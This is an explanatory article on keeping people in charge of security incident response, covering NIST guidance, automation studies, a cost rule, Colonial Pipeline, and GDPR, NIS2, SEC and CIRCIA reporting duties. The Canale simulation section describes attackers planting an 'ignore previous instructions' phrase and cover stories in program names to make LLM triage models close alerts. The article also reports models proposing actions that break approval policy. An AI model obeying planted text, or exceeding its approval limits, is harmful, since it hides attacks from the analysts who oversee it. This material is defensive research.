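# Why diplomatic, reputational and regulatory consequences keep people in charge of incident response decisions

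## What incident response automates, and which consequences lie outside the security data

Incident response means detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from a security breach or a harmful action by an automated system. Larger organisations usually run it from a security operations centre, a team that watches alerts from computers and networks around the clock. For most of the field's history, people investigated incidents and software carried out single steps on their instruction. Software can now do much of the investigating too, and it can isolate a machine or disable an account within seconds of an alert. A responder looking at a recommended action while the attacker is still moving may therefore ask why the software should wait for a person.

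People stay in charge of incident response decisions partly because software makes mistakes, and partly because regulators, investors, customers, police and foreign governments react to both an incident and the way the victim handles it. The facts that would predict their reactions seldom appear in the logs that response software reads.

### The stages of a response and the people in it

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 version described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually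 finish within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

Revision 3 replaces the circle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation: settling policy and authority, knowing which systems and data exist, and safeguarding them. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Respond includes containment (stopping the incident from spreading), eradication (removing the malware and closing the way in), and reporting and communication, such as calling a regulator.

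Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting their security tools contain incidents automatically by quarantining malware, moving an infected computer to an isolated network or halting an infected program, as long as staff can still choose actions by hand. But for notifying police and regulators, they recommend written criteria, management approval and designated people to make the contact.

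Incident handlers once did nearly all of this alone. The 2025 guidance also lists executives, who may have the authority to shut down a critical service; lawyers; press officers; human resources staff, in case an employee caused the incident; and the owners of the affected systems. It includes police both as a body to notify and as a possible source of extra handlers. Outside counsel, cyber insurers, independent forensic firms and public communications teams may also join as an incident grows, according to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

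Even a technical choice can require one of these people. Responders sometimes divert an intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can watch the intruder and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to consult the legal department first, and warn that delaying containment may let the intruder reach other systems.

### From firewall rules to response agents

Automation began with decisions that rarely needed review. A firewall drops traffic that matches a rule, and antivirus software quarantines a file that matches a known sample. Next came playbooks, which are written sequences of response steps for one type of incident. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) products can run all or part of a playbook. A phishing playbook might remove the message from every mailbox, block the sender and reset the password of anyone who clicked.

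A playbook suits the incident its author anticipated. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proof of concept for a more flexible system, describes static playbooks as poor at adapting to changed conditions or distinguishing high-impact from low-impact interventions. The system uses a language model to propose how an attack may continue and discards hypotheses that do not match the actual network. It then ranks containment options by safety and cost, but still refers high-risk actions to a person.

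*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) goes further, treating response as a decision problem under partial observation, in which the agent must choose actions using only alerts and logs, without seeing the true state of the network. A single language model interprets the evidence, reasons about the attack, plans by simulating possible actions, and acts. It recovered from test incidents 23% faster than the baselines. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a language-model defender that, without retraining, matched the strongest purpose-trained agent submitted to CAGE-2, a simulated network-defence contest.

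Real incidents involve organisational rules that a simulation can leave out. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) had models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security centre, then ran a fixed rule-checker over the drafts. The models were capable planners but poor at respecting approval requirements. The checker removed 466 actions that required approval and broke the centre's policy, and removing them did not reduce coverage of the tasks that human analysts had put in their own plans.

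The organisation's own software may also cause an incident. *AIR* (2026) adapts incident response to harmful actions by AI agents and finds the older methods hard to transfer, partly because whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on intent and context that no fixed policy captures. An agent's side effects can also build up across several tools before anyone notices, which complicates containment.

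### How fast attackers move, and how much of the response runs by machine

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that criminal intruders in 2025 had an average "breakout time", the interval between first access and the first move to another system, of 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calculated that this was 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest case took 27 seconds. In a later report on its threat hunting, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

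*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, covers break-ins where one criminal group passes its access to another. The median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that the pattern appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations. The time fell largely because the first group now tends to install the second group's tools during the break-in, so the figure reflects a change in how criminals divide their work, not how long a typical victim has to respond. Across all of Mandiant's cases, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before detection, and in espionage cases the median was 122 days.

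CrowdStrike and Mandiant sell services that fast attacks make more attractive, but there is little doubt that attacks are getting faster. Someone who has to wake up, read an alert and approve a step will struggle to act within 29 minutes and cannot act within 27 seconds. This is a strong argument for letting software contain an intrusion, but a much weaker one for letting it notify a regulator or name a culprit, because delaying a public statement by a few hours does not let an intruder get further into the network.

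Security teams use AI widely, but mostly in limited ways. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 78% of respondents' organisations actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier, and that 39% use it for automated incident response. Only 7% of the users called their deployment fully autonomous. Without human review, 37% would trust AI decisions in incident response and 49% would trust them in classifying threats. All 536 respondents came from organisations that were implementing AI or planning to, so the sample leans towards adopters. Crowley found that 79% of security centres used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had those tools in a defined workflow. Much of the use therefore comes from individual analysts choosing to consult an AI assistant.

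IBM (2026) found that one in four organisations had still not adopted AI and automation in security operations. Those that had adopted them reported breach costs almost $2 million lower, against a global average of $4.99 million, though they may well be better run in other ways too. In Britain, 32% of organisations use AI and automation extensively in security operations, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*.

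Practitioners disagree about how far to automate incident response. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one member of a security team called automated response actions too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, and said of a wrongly locked account that "the admin can unlock it the next day". Experts who spoke to the trade magazine CRN for *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks* favoured speed and accepted some risk of business disruption. Both sides are weighing only harm to the organisation's own systems and staff. The locked account supports the case for speed because nobody outside the organisation needs to hear about it.

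### Consequences that come from other people's reactions

A second-order consequence is an effect of how outsiders react to the incident or the response, rather than a technical effect of either. A response can succeed technically and still have bad second-order consequences, as three invented cases illustrate.

In the regulatory case, an employer's software finds malware on a payroll server, wipes the machine and rebuilds it in four minutes. The data protection authority later asks whose records the intruder copied, but wiping the machine destroyed the evidence. The authority treats the missing evidence as a separate failing.

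An automated response can stop an attack and still damage a company's reputation. For example, an online pharmacy's software might stop a password-guessing attack on a Friday evening by locking 40,000 customer accounts. Patients who then cannot reorder insulin might spend the weekend telling journalists about the lockout.

In the diplomatic case, a shipping company's software traces an intrusion to a block of internet addresses and posts them to a public list of attackers. The addresses belong to a foreign ministry whose servers the intruders had hijacked. The ministry's government is negotiating a port lease with the company and reads the listing as an accusation.

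In each case the deciding fact was outside the security data. A negotiator knew about the port lease. The pharmacy's customer service staff could have said who orders on a Friday. The employer's lawyers may have remembered how the authority handled the last firm that lost its evidence.

The NIST guidance, too, includes considerations that software cannot readily measure. Nelson and colleagues give examples of factors for judging an incident: the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, the stage of the attack, the character of the attacker, and the prospects of recovery. Inventories and logs provide much of the information needed to assess most of these. The guidance also recommends that incident decisions take account of the organisation's other risks, including reputational risk, which no sensor measures.

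### What "resists automation" can mean

People who call a response decision resistant to automation may be making any of three claims. These are worth distinguishing because different events would prove each one wrong.

One objection to automating these decisions is that the software lacks the relevant facts. This is largely an engineering problem, and connecting the software to the contract register, the legal department's files and a news feed would reduce it. Some gaps would remain because some of what matters was only ever said on the telephone, and some of it, such as how a minister will take the news, nobody knows yet.

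A different claim is that nobody can test the machine's judgement, because the cases are rare and unlike one another. An organisation that locks thousands of accounts a year soon learns how often the lock was a mistake. But it may warn a foreign government about an intrusion only once in a decade, and the next warning will involve a different government and a different dispute. The experiments above do not fill this gap, because they measured recovery time, performance in a simulated network and compliance with written policy, not how regulators or customers reacted to the response. Testing is limited even where cases are common. Bromiley found that only 25% of practitioners track recall, the share of real threats that their AI tools catch.

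People also get little practice at rare decisions. Having few cases to learn from is a reason to distrust anyone's confidence, but it does not by itself show that a person would choose better than a machine.

The last claim is that law, or legitimacy in the eyes of those affected, requires a person to answer for the decision. NIST's call for management approval before anyone contacts the police is a mild example. The claim would hold even if a machine never made mistakes, because an authority investigating a company's silence wants to question whoever chose it, and an accused government wants to know who stands behind the accusation. A policy engine, which is software that checks proposed actions against written rules, can require a person's approval but cannot answer for the decision itself. Requiring a person does not guarantee good decisions, since someone who approves whatever the system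 recommends contributes little more than their name.

Better models with access to more of an organisation's records could weaken the claims about missing facts and untested judgement. The claim about accountability would stand until legislators, or the people affected, accepted something other than a person as accountable.

### Schneier's case against full automation, and what has changed

The security technologist Bruce Schneier published *Security Orchestration and Incident Response* on his blog, Schneier on Security, in March 2017, after a trade fair full of companies promising to replace incident responders with computers. His premise was that "you can only automate what you're certain about". He thought antivirus, firewalls, patching and authentication could be automated because they are right almost all the time and other measures catch their errors. He excluded incident response because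 responders never know everything that is happening and face an opponent who adapts.

He also did not think more data would solve this problem. He compared the vendors with American military planners of the 1990s, who expected satellites, drones and sensors to eliminate the uncertainty of war and were proved wrong in Afghanistan and Iraq. He instead proposed "orchestration", in which people work out what is happening and software carries out the actions that follow. His own company, by then part of IBM, sold tools for this. But he expected computers to learn to operate under uncertainty and eventually replace people in real-time response, perhaps within the lifetimes of his readers' children.

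Much of that has arrived early. The essay described automation as fixed, which was true of a playbook. An agent that forms a hypothesis from partial evidence, acts on it and revises it does much of what Schneier reserved for people. Attackers have gained as well. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* recalls a 2025 essay in which Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned of AI systems that find flaws, write exploits and launch attacks faster than any human defender can respond. It also notes that until a few years ago a human in the loop "wasn't really a choice", because the technology could not finish the job alone. In an interview that Google Cloud published, Schneier said he expected an arms race lasting several years, in which defenders would have powerful automation too.

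Schneier still has doubts about automation, but his reasons have changed. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue that AI agents must make decisions based on observations they cannot trust. For instance, an intruder who can write to a log can plant text there for the agent to read. The paper proposes new systems to protect the integrity of an agent's inputs, processing and outputs. In the summer of 2026, an industry assessment in Stratechery's *Autonomy and Innovation* held that fully automated attack looked possible, but that nobody had yet shown the same for the core work of defence.

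All of this concerns uncertainty about what is happening inside a network. Schneier's 2017 argument did not depend on who must answer to a regulator or a foreign ministry. Progress since then has made his argument dated, but it has not changed that requirement.

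## Sorting containment actions: what a machine may do alone

The case for letting software act alone is strongest in containment, but containment ranges from quarantining one file to closing a fuel pipeline. Before automating any containment action, an organisation needs a list of those its software can take and a way to sort them.

The list should pair each action with the thing it acts on, because isolating a receptionist's laptop is very different from isolating a hospital's medication server. Most entries come from playbooks, and others come from the default settings of security products, which staff easily overlook because the vendor chose them.

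### Four questions about each action

Sorting containment actions starts with whether the organisation can undo each one and how long that takes. Staff can reconnect a laptop in a minute. They can rebuild a wiped server, but they cannot recover the evidence that was on it. One command may stop industrial equipment that takes days to restart, so the delay that matters is the time until service returns.

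Sorting an action also depends on who it affects outside the organisation. An employee who loses access for an hour calls the help desk, but a customer or supplier may go to a lawyer or a journalist.

Some actions also have legal or diplomatic consequences. Interrupting an essential service may require the operator to report it, and deleting records that a court has ordered a company to keep is an offence in many countries. If a company blocks every internet address registered in one country, that country's government may see the block as an accusation.

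It also matters whether the software's data include the facts needed for the decision. A log may record that a server sent files to an unfamiliar address but not that the address belongs to an auditor who started work that morning.

The table applies these questions to some common actions. The answers are illustrative and will differ between organisations.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who outside feels it? | Legal duty or message? | Are the facts in the data? | Who decides |
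|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file on a laptop | Yes, in minutes | Nobody | No | Yes | Software |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Yes, in minutes | Usually nobody | No | Mostly | Software |
| Disable a senior manager's account | Yes, in minutes | Perhaps the other side in a negotiation | Rarely | Partly | Software, which alerts a person at once |
| Lock thousands of customer accounts | Yes, but customers will have noticed | Customers, then the press | Possibly | Partly | A person, within a short time limit |
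| Cut a supplier's connection | Yes, in hours | The supplier and its customers | Possibly, under the contract | Rarely | A person |
| Wipe and rebuild a server | No | Nobody at first | Often, if it held personal data | Rarely | A person, after copying the disk |
| Shut down an industrial control system | Slowly | The public | Often | No | A person on shift with authority to do it |

An organisation can sometimes split an action that fails one of these tests. Software can isolate a compromised server immediately, which stops the intruder and leaves the disk intact, and a person can decide later whether to wipe it.

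### The low-regret test

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), an American research centre, has a well-developed method for this kind of sorting. APL noticed that many organisations require their own staff to approve response actions, yet trust an antivirus vendor to take the same actions even though they don't see the information or reasoning behind them. APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) points out that anyone with a laptop benefits from such automation daily. APL therefore recommends asking when to automate an action, rather than whether to.

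The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends sorting automated responses to threat intelligence (reports of the addresses, files and techniques that attackers use) into low-regret and high-regret actions. CISA calls an action low-regret if it is "extremely unlikely to disrupt operations" even when the intelligence is wrong, and high-regret if it may affect operations. Blocking an address that nobody in the company has ever contacted is low-regret, because the company loses nothing if the report is wrong.

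Watson and Hancock (2018), in *Low-Regret Response Actions*, combine regret with benefit to give four groups:

- **High benefit, low regret.** These are documented responses to well-understood threats. Vendors already automate many of them, and an organisation can add those that its own written procedures authorise.
- **Low benefit, low regret.** The threat is unconfirmed but the action is harmless. Watson and Hancock consider this the best place to add automation, because vendors rarely take such actions by default.
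- **High benefit, high regret.** People should oversee these actions, and the organisation needs some other protection while they decide.
- **Low benefit, high regret.** The organisation should investigate until it knows enough to move the action into another group.

They also suggest ways to move an action into the group that a machine may do alone. One is to ask analysts which missing fact would have shown that the action was safe, then check whether some system in the organisation already holds that fact. Another is to carry out a disruptive step on a schedule, even when nothing is wrong. For instance, a company that restarts its web servers from a clean copy every night will learn when a restart disturbs nobody, and can let software restart them after an alert at those times.

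The method's weakness is that CISA's definition measures regret by disruption to operations. The invented shipping company disrupted none of its own operations when it publicly listed a foreign ministry's addresses, so the listing would count as low-regret. The definition needs a separate measure for outside reactions.

### A rule for acting at once or waiting

Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, propose a defensive AI system that weighs costs against benefits using preferences that people have supplied beforehand. A simple rule of this kind, with outside reactions kept separate, is that acting at once beats waiting for a person when

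$$pL > (1-p)W + S$$

where p is the chance that the alert is true, L is the loss avoided by speed, W is the direct cost of a wrongful action, and S is the expected outside cost that an informed person would have avoided.

If the alert is true, acting at once saves L. If it is false, the organisation incurs W with no benefit. S has no factor of (1 − p) because outsiders may react just as strongly to a justified action as to a mistaken one. Costs that arise only after a false alarm, such as compensating a customer whom the software locked out, belong in W. The rule also assumes that the person would recognise a false alarm, which favours leaving the decision to people.

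Two cases with invented figures show how the rule works. In the first, software detects what looks like ransomware on an employee's laptop. Suppose p is 0.9, L is $20,000, W is $1,000 and S is close to zero. The expected gain from speed is $18,000 and the expected cost of a mistake is $100, so the software should isolate the laptop. With these costs, it should do so even on weak evidence, because the expected gain exceeds the expected cost whenever p is above about 0.05.

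In the second case, the alert concerns a pipeline control system and the proposed action is to shut the pipeline down. Suppose p is again 0.9, L is $2 million, W is $5 million and S is unknown. The expected gain is $1.8 million and the expected cost of a mistake is $500,000. Automatic shutdown is therefore better only if S is below $1.3 million.

A better detector would help less than one might expect. If p rises to 0.99, the W term falls from $500,000 to $50,000 and the limit on S rises to $1.93 million. With a perfect detector, the W term disappears and the rule becomes L > S. If an informed person would have avoided more than $2 million in outside costs, no improvement in detection can justify letting the software act alone. **Greater confidence in detection shrinks the W term and leaves S untouched.**

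A rough estimate of S is often enough. For example, stopping a region's fuel supply could clearly cost outsiders more than $1.3 million. A later section covers how well anyone can estimate S.

L, the loss avoided by speed, also depends on how long the person takes to decide. If a supervisor on shift can decide within minutes, L might be only $200,000. The expected gain would then be $180,000, less than the $500,000 expected cost of a mistake, so waiting would be better even if S were zero.

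### What a simulation found about automatic containment

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how much faster automatic containment is and how often it is wrong. The study used a simulated company, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure, to test a design from Canale's earlier essay. The company had 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources, which produced about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with innocent activity that resembles an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

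In this design, detectors flag unusual events and software combines the flags that concern the same person, device or service into alerts. Spreading suspicion between linked identities raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81%, at ten false alarms a day. A language model then classifies each alert as "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", based on the alert and up to 25 of the events behind it, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.

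Canale tested containment by feeding the model's verdicts from one two-day run, which included 73 attack cases, into a response simulator. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated response contained 32 of the 73 attack cases at a median of 28.7 minutes and needed 76 reviews a day.

Under automatic containment, a malicious verdict with confidence of at least 0.8 isolated the account or machine at once. A benign verdict closed the alert, and everything else went to a person. This policy contained only 17 cases, at a median of 8.9 minutes, with 6 reviews a day. It took 16 automatic actions a day, 2 of them against innocent activity. With a stricter threshold of 0.95, it took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. Canale scored a day and a half of the run, so the totals were about three wrongful actions at the 0.8 threshold and two at 0.95. That difference is too small to show that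 the stricter threshold helped.

Automatic containment was about three times as fast as containment with simulated human review, but it contained roughly half as many attacks. The median times cover different sets of cases, so automatic containment may have been faster only because the model acted on the attacks that were easiest to recognise. The simulation also represented the reviewer only as a delay drawn from working hours, which leaves out the mistakes an analyst might make after dozens of alerts in a day.

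Canale attributes some of the losses from automation to attacks that the model classified as benign. Closing an alert therefore belongs on the list of actions too. Nobody outside the organization notices when an alert is closed, but the action is hard to undo because nobody looks at the alert again. Software could be allowed to isolate machines but not to close alerts, though Canale's simulator did not include this policy.

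Other experiments showed that letting a language model dismiss alerts can be risky. The detection stage had found 39 of the 73 attacks in the same run. Adding a language model removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also left 12 to 17 of those 39 attacks without an alert.

Intruders could make this worse through text they controlled, such as a program's name. Planted instructions like "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but plausible cover stories did. One program name described a debugging session that the reliability team had supposedly authorised. An attacker who saw each verdict and tried again got the smaller of two Google models to close 56% of the remaining cases within eight attempts. The larger model, Gemini 4, closed 17% within four attempts.

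An organisation also cannot use a model's stated confidence as p in the decision rule without checking it. Canale checked with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. One of the two Google models scored 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time, and the other scored 0.18. A small model that Canale trained on labelled alerts gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so a threshold on confidence could not separate its good answers from its bad ones. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the share of alerts it dismissed for attacks of types it had not seen from 36% to between 43% and 86%.

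The results were much better when a policy fixed in advance limited which alerts the model could close. The test did not include containment. Rare, severe signals and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only if its confidence was 0.9 or more.

Across three simulated two-day runs, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's answer. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and lost none, while cutting false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The small trained model lost 15 of the 25 but could not keep the 102 from analysts. An attacker using cover stories failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. Gemini 4 lost four attacks on three new runs generated after Canale had fixed the design.

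The simulated conditions favor the software. Every system keeps logs, and the records that link people to their devices are complete. The recommended design found 88% of attacks of the types that Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of the other types. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, Canale's systems detected the test intruders only once on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

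The simulated company also suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of its size would, which raises p. Two wrongful actions in 16 give a p of about 0.88, close to the 0.9 in the worked cases. If attacks were fifty times rarer and innocent lookalikes stayed as common, the software would take about 0.3 justified actions and 2 wrongful ones a day, and p would fall to about 0.12. Isolating the laptop would still pass the rule, with an expected gain of $2,400 against a cost of $880. Shutting down the pipeline would fail by about $4 million, even without counting S. Canale likewise concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of high-confidence cases in which a mistake would have little effect.

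### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

The Colonial Pipeline runs 5,500 miles from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive described the 2021 shutdown to a House committee in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a shutdown of the whole pipeline. Staff began it at about 5:55 and confirmed by 6:10 that every line was down.

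The supervisor did not need to ask anyone, because everyone at Colonial, from field operators to the chief executive, may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk. This is advance authorisation, or permission given before an incident to take a defined action, though Colonial gave it to people rather than to software.

Blount said the aim was to keep the malware out of the separate network that controls the pipeline. Nobody yet knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and he called a complete shutdown the surest way to contain it.

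Blount told senators that the entire pipeline had never been down before that morning, except for a couple of hours at the turn of the year 2000 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Staff returned some local lines to manual operation within hours, but the company did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of Wednesday 12 May. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in queues at the pump. The authorities let truck drivers work longer hours and carry more fuel. Reuters' *Cyber defenses compromised ahead of hack* reported a spike in gasoline prices and local shortages, and called the episode a major political headache for President Biden.

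The ransom note proved that criminals had broken in, but not that malware would spread to the control network, which the shutdown was meant to prevent. For a decision like this, p should be the chance of that spread. A month later, investigators had still not confirmed any evidence that the intruders had reached the control network, and Blount said that the group responsible, DarkSide, did not typically attack such systems. The order may still have been right, since the supervisor could not have known this at dawn on 7 May.

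It is less clear that having a person decide reduced the consequences outside the company. Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021) put the delay between discovery and shutdown at roughly an hour. The supervisor then took the same action that a simple automatic playbook would have taken in seconds. In his account, Blount gives containment as the reason for the order and does not mention anyone weighing it against a fuel shortage.

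Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether the company's cost-benefit analyses had ever included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy. Blount replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way", and said the company had always focused on running the pipeline safely because the public depended on it. He also said he worried on the first day about ambulances and other emergency services, but he gave this as his reason for wanting a fast restart.

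S is a reason to wait only if the decision-maker knows about the outside consequences and can reduce them. At Colonial, that might have meant keeping more lines running by hand. But the supervisor's options had narrowed well before the attack. Many of the older workers who knew how to run the lines by hand had been retiring, Blount said in Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*.

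In May 2022 the federal pipeline safety regulator sought to penalise Colonial, partly because the company lacked a communication plan for manual operation, which the regulator argued had worsened the shortages. The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that an operator may prefer to assess the situation before deciding what to run by hand. The firm also suggested that the regulator might be stretching its safety powers to achieve political outcomes.

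The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover made a similar choice in 2025. It announced in early September that it had shut down its systems to limit an attack. The announcement did not name the person who gave the order. The company's factories did not begin to restart until October. Much of the outside cost fell on suppliers that had no orders to fill, and the company's security logs could not have shown which of them would run out of cash first. The British government agreed to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion to support the supply chain.

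## Deciding whether an incident must be reported to regulators and investors

A company that has stopped an attack may still have to report it. In the European Union and the United States, it may owe separate reports to a data protection authority, a cybersecurity agency and its own investors, each with its own deadline. Software can count the hours to a deadline, but it is harder to determine when the count began, because most of these deadlines start when the organisation knows or concludes something about the incident. Someone must usually also judge whether the incident is serious enough for the law to apply.

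### What starts each deadline

The table covers four sets of rules that a large company might face.

| Rule | Recipient | What starts the time | Time limit | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (US) | Investors, through a public filing | The company determines that the incident is material | Four business days | Whether a reasonable investor would consider it important |
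| GDPR, Article 33 (EU) | Data protection authority | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Whether risk to people is unlikely |
| NIS2, Article 23 (EU) | National cyber response team or another authority | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a notification, and a month after that for a final report | Whether the disruption, loss or harm to others is serious enough |
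| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | The organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, or pays a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | Whether the incident is "substantial" |

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to report a breach unless it is "unlikely to result in a risk to the rights and freedoms of natural persons". An organisation that cannot tell whether the breach endangers anyone therefore has to report it. It must do so within 72 hours where feasible, and explain the delay if it reports later. It can supply details in stages, and it must keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report.

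Under joint guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The guidance allows a short investigation first, but a regulator may disagree about when that investigation should have ended. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in 2020 after such a disagreement. Staff at Twitter's American parent company had identified a possible breach by 3 January 2019, but they left the data protection officer off the internal ticket. The officer learned of it on 7 January, and the company notified the Commission the next day. The Commission held that Twitter's Irish company should have known by 3 January.

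An AI agent investigating an incident might establish at 2 a.m. that an intruder has copied customer records, hours before anyone reads its summary. The GDPR does not specify whether the company becomes aware of the breach when the agent finds it or when a person reads about it. After the Twitter case, a company would be unwise to rely on the later time.

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport and health. An incident is significant under NIS2 if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The early warning that the organisation must send to the authorities has to indicate, where applicable, whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, the European Commission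 has added numerical tests, such as a direct loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duties do not yet apply because they depend on a final rule. CISA sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

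CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. They would have to report a ransom payment even when the attack was too minor to report by itself, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would also have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, and CISA could issue subpoenas, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026).

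Software could apply CIRCIA's deadline for reporting ransom payments more easily than its deadline for reporting incidents. The first depends on a factual condition, because records show whether a company paid, when and how much. The second can depend on whether a loss of confidentiality was substantial, an evaluative condition that someone has to judge. A later section examines how far duties like these can be turned into code.

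### How Europe may change its reporting rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single reporting point for cyber and data incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would run it, and it would take the reports required under five laws, including the GDPR and NIS2, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that under the Council's version each country would set up its own entry point, supported by an EU-level information point.

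Both versions would extend the GDPR reporting deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk to people. Neither change is law yet. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* on 22 October that the Council was about to negotiate with the European Parliament.

A single form would save a company from entering the same facts several times, but the company would still have to decide whether the incident qualified under each law. A company must now report an incident if it cannot rule out risk, but under the proposed threshold it would have grounds not to report unless it could show that a high risk was likely. That would reduce the number of reports and give more weight to the company's judgement.

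### Materiality depends on how other people react

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to report important events on Form 8-K between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form covers only material cybersecurity incidents. In the release that adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) used the established test from American court cases. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it weight in an investment decision, or if it would significantly alter the total mix of available information. The SEC added that companies should resolve doubts in favour of investors.

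The release gives examples of what may make an incident material: harm to a company's reputation, customer or supplier relationships, or competitiveness, and the possibility of lawsuits or regulatory action, including by foreign authorities. **The legal test therefore includes an incident's indirect consequences.** To decide whether it must disclose, a company has to predict how customers, courts and regulators will react, and some of them will react to the disclosure itself.

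One reporting duty can therefore affect another. If a company reports a breach to a European data protection authority and expects an investigation, that prospect may help make the incident material to American investors.

The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may or may not happen depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. This resembles an expected-value calculation, though the Court gave no figure above which an event becomes material. The SEC also declined to give a figure for cybersecurity incidents, reasoning that serious damage to a reputation may be hard to quantify and might not cross a financial threshold. A theft of information might cost the company little but still be material because of the harm to the people whose information was stolen.

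Regulators can set numerical thresholds for reporting, as the EU does with its €500,000 test for cloud providers. But that test triggers a report to an authority, which can set it aside if the incident is unimportant. A public filing about an unimportant incident may mislead investors, and failing to make a necessary filing may mislead them more.

The four business days start when the company determines that the incident is material, which the SEC expects will usually be later than the day of discovery. To stop companies from postponing that decision, the rule requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay". The SEC gives examples of what would break this requirement:

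- putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene;
- extending the deadlines for assessing an incident's severity;
- changing the criteria for telling management about an incident.

If an engineer edits an escalation rule in an automated playbook during an incident, perhaps only to reduce the number of alerts, investigators may think the company was stalling.

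A company also cannot wait until it knows everything about an incident before deciding whether to report it. The SEC notes that the theft of a large quantity of especially important data may be enough to show that an incident is material while the investigation continues. The company then files what it knows about the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, and adds missing information in an amendment. It can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

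### Delaying disclosure for national security

A company may postpone an Item 1.05 filing if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for national security. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs a special order from the SEC.

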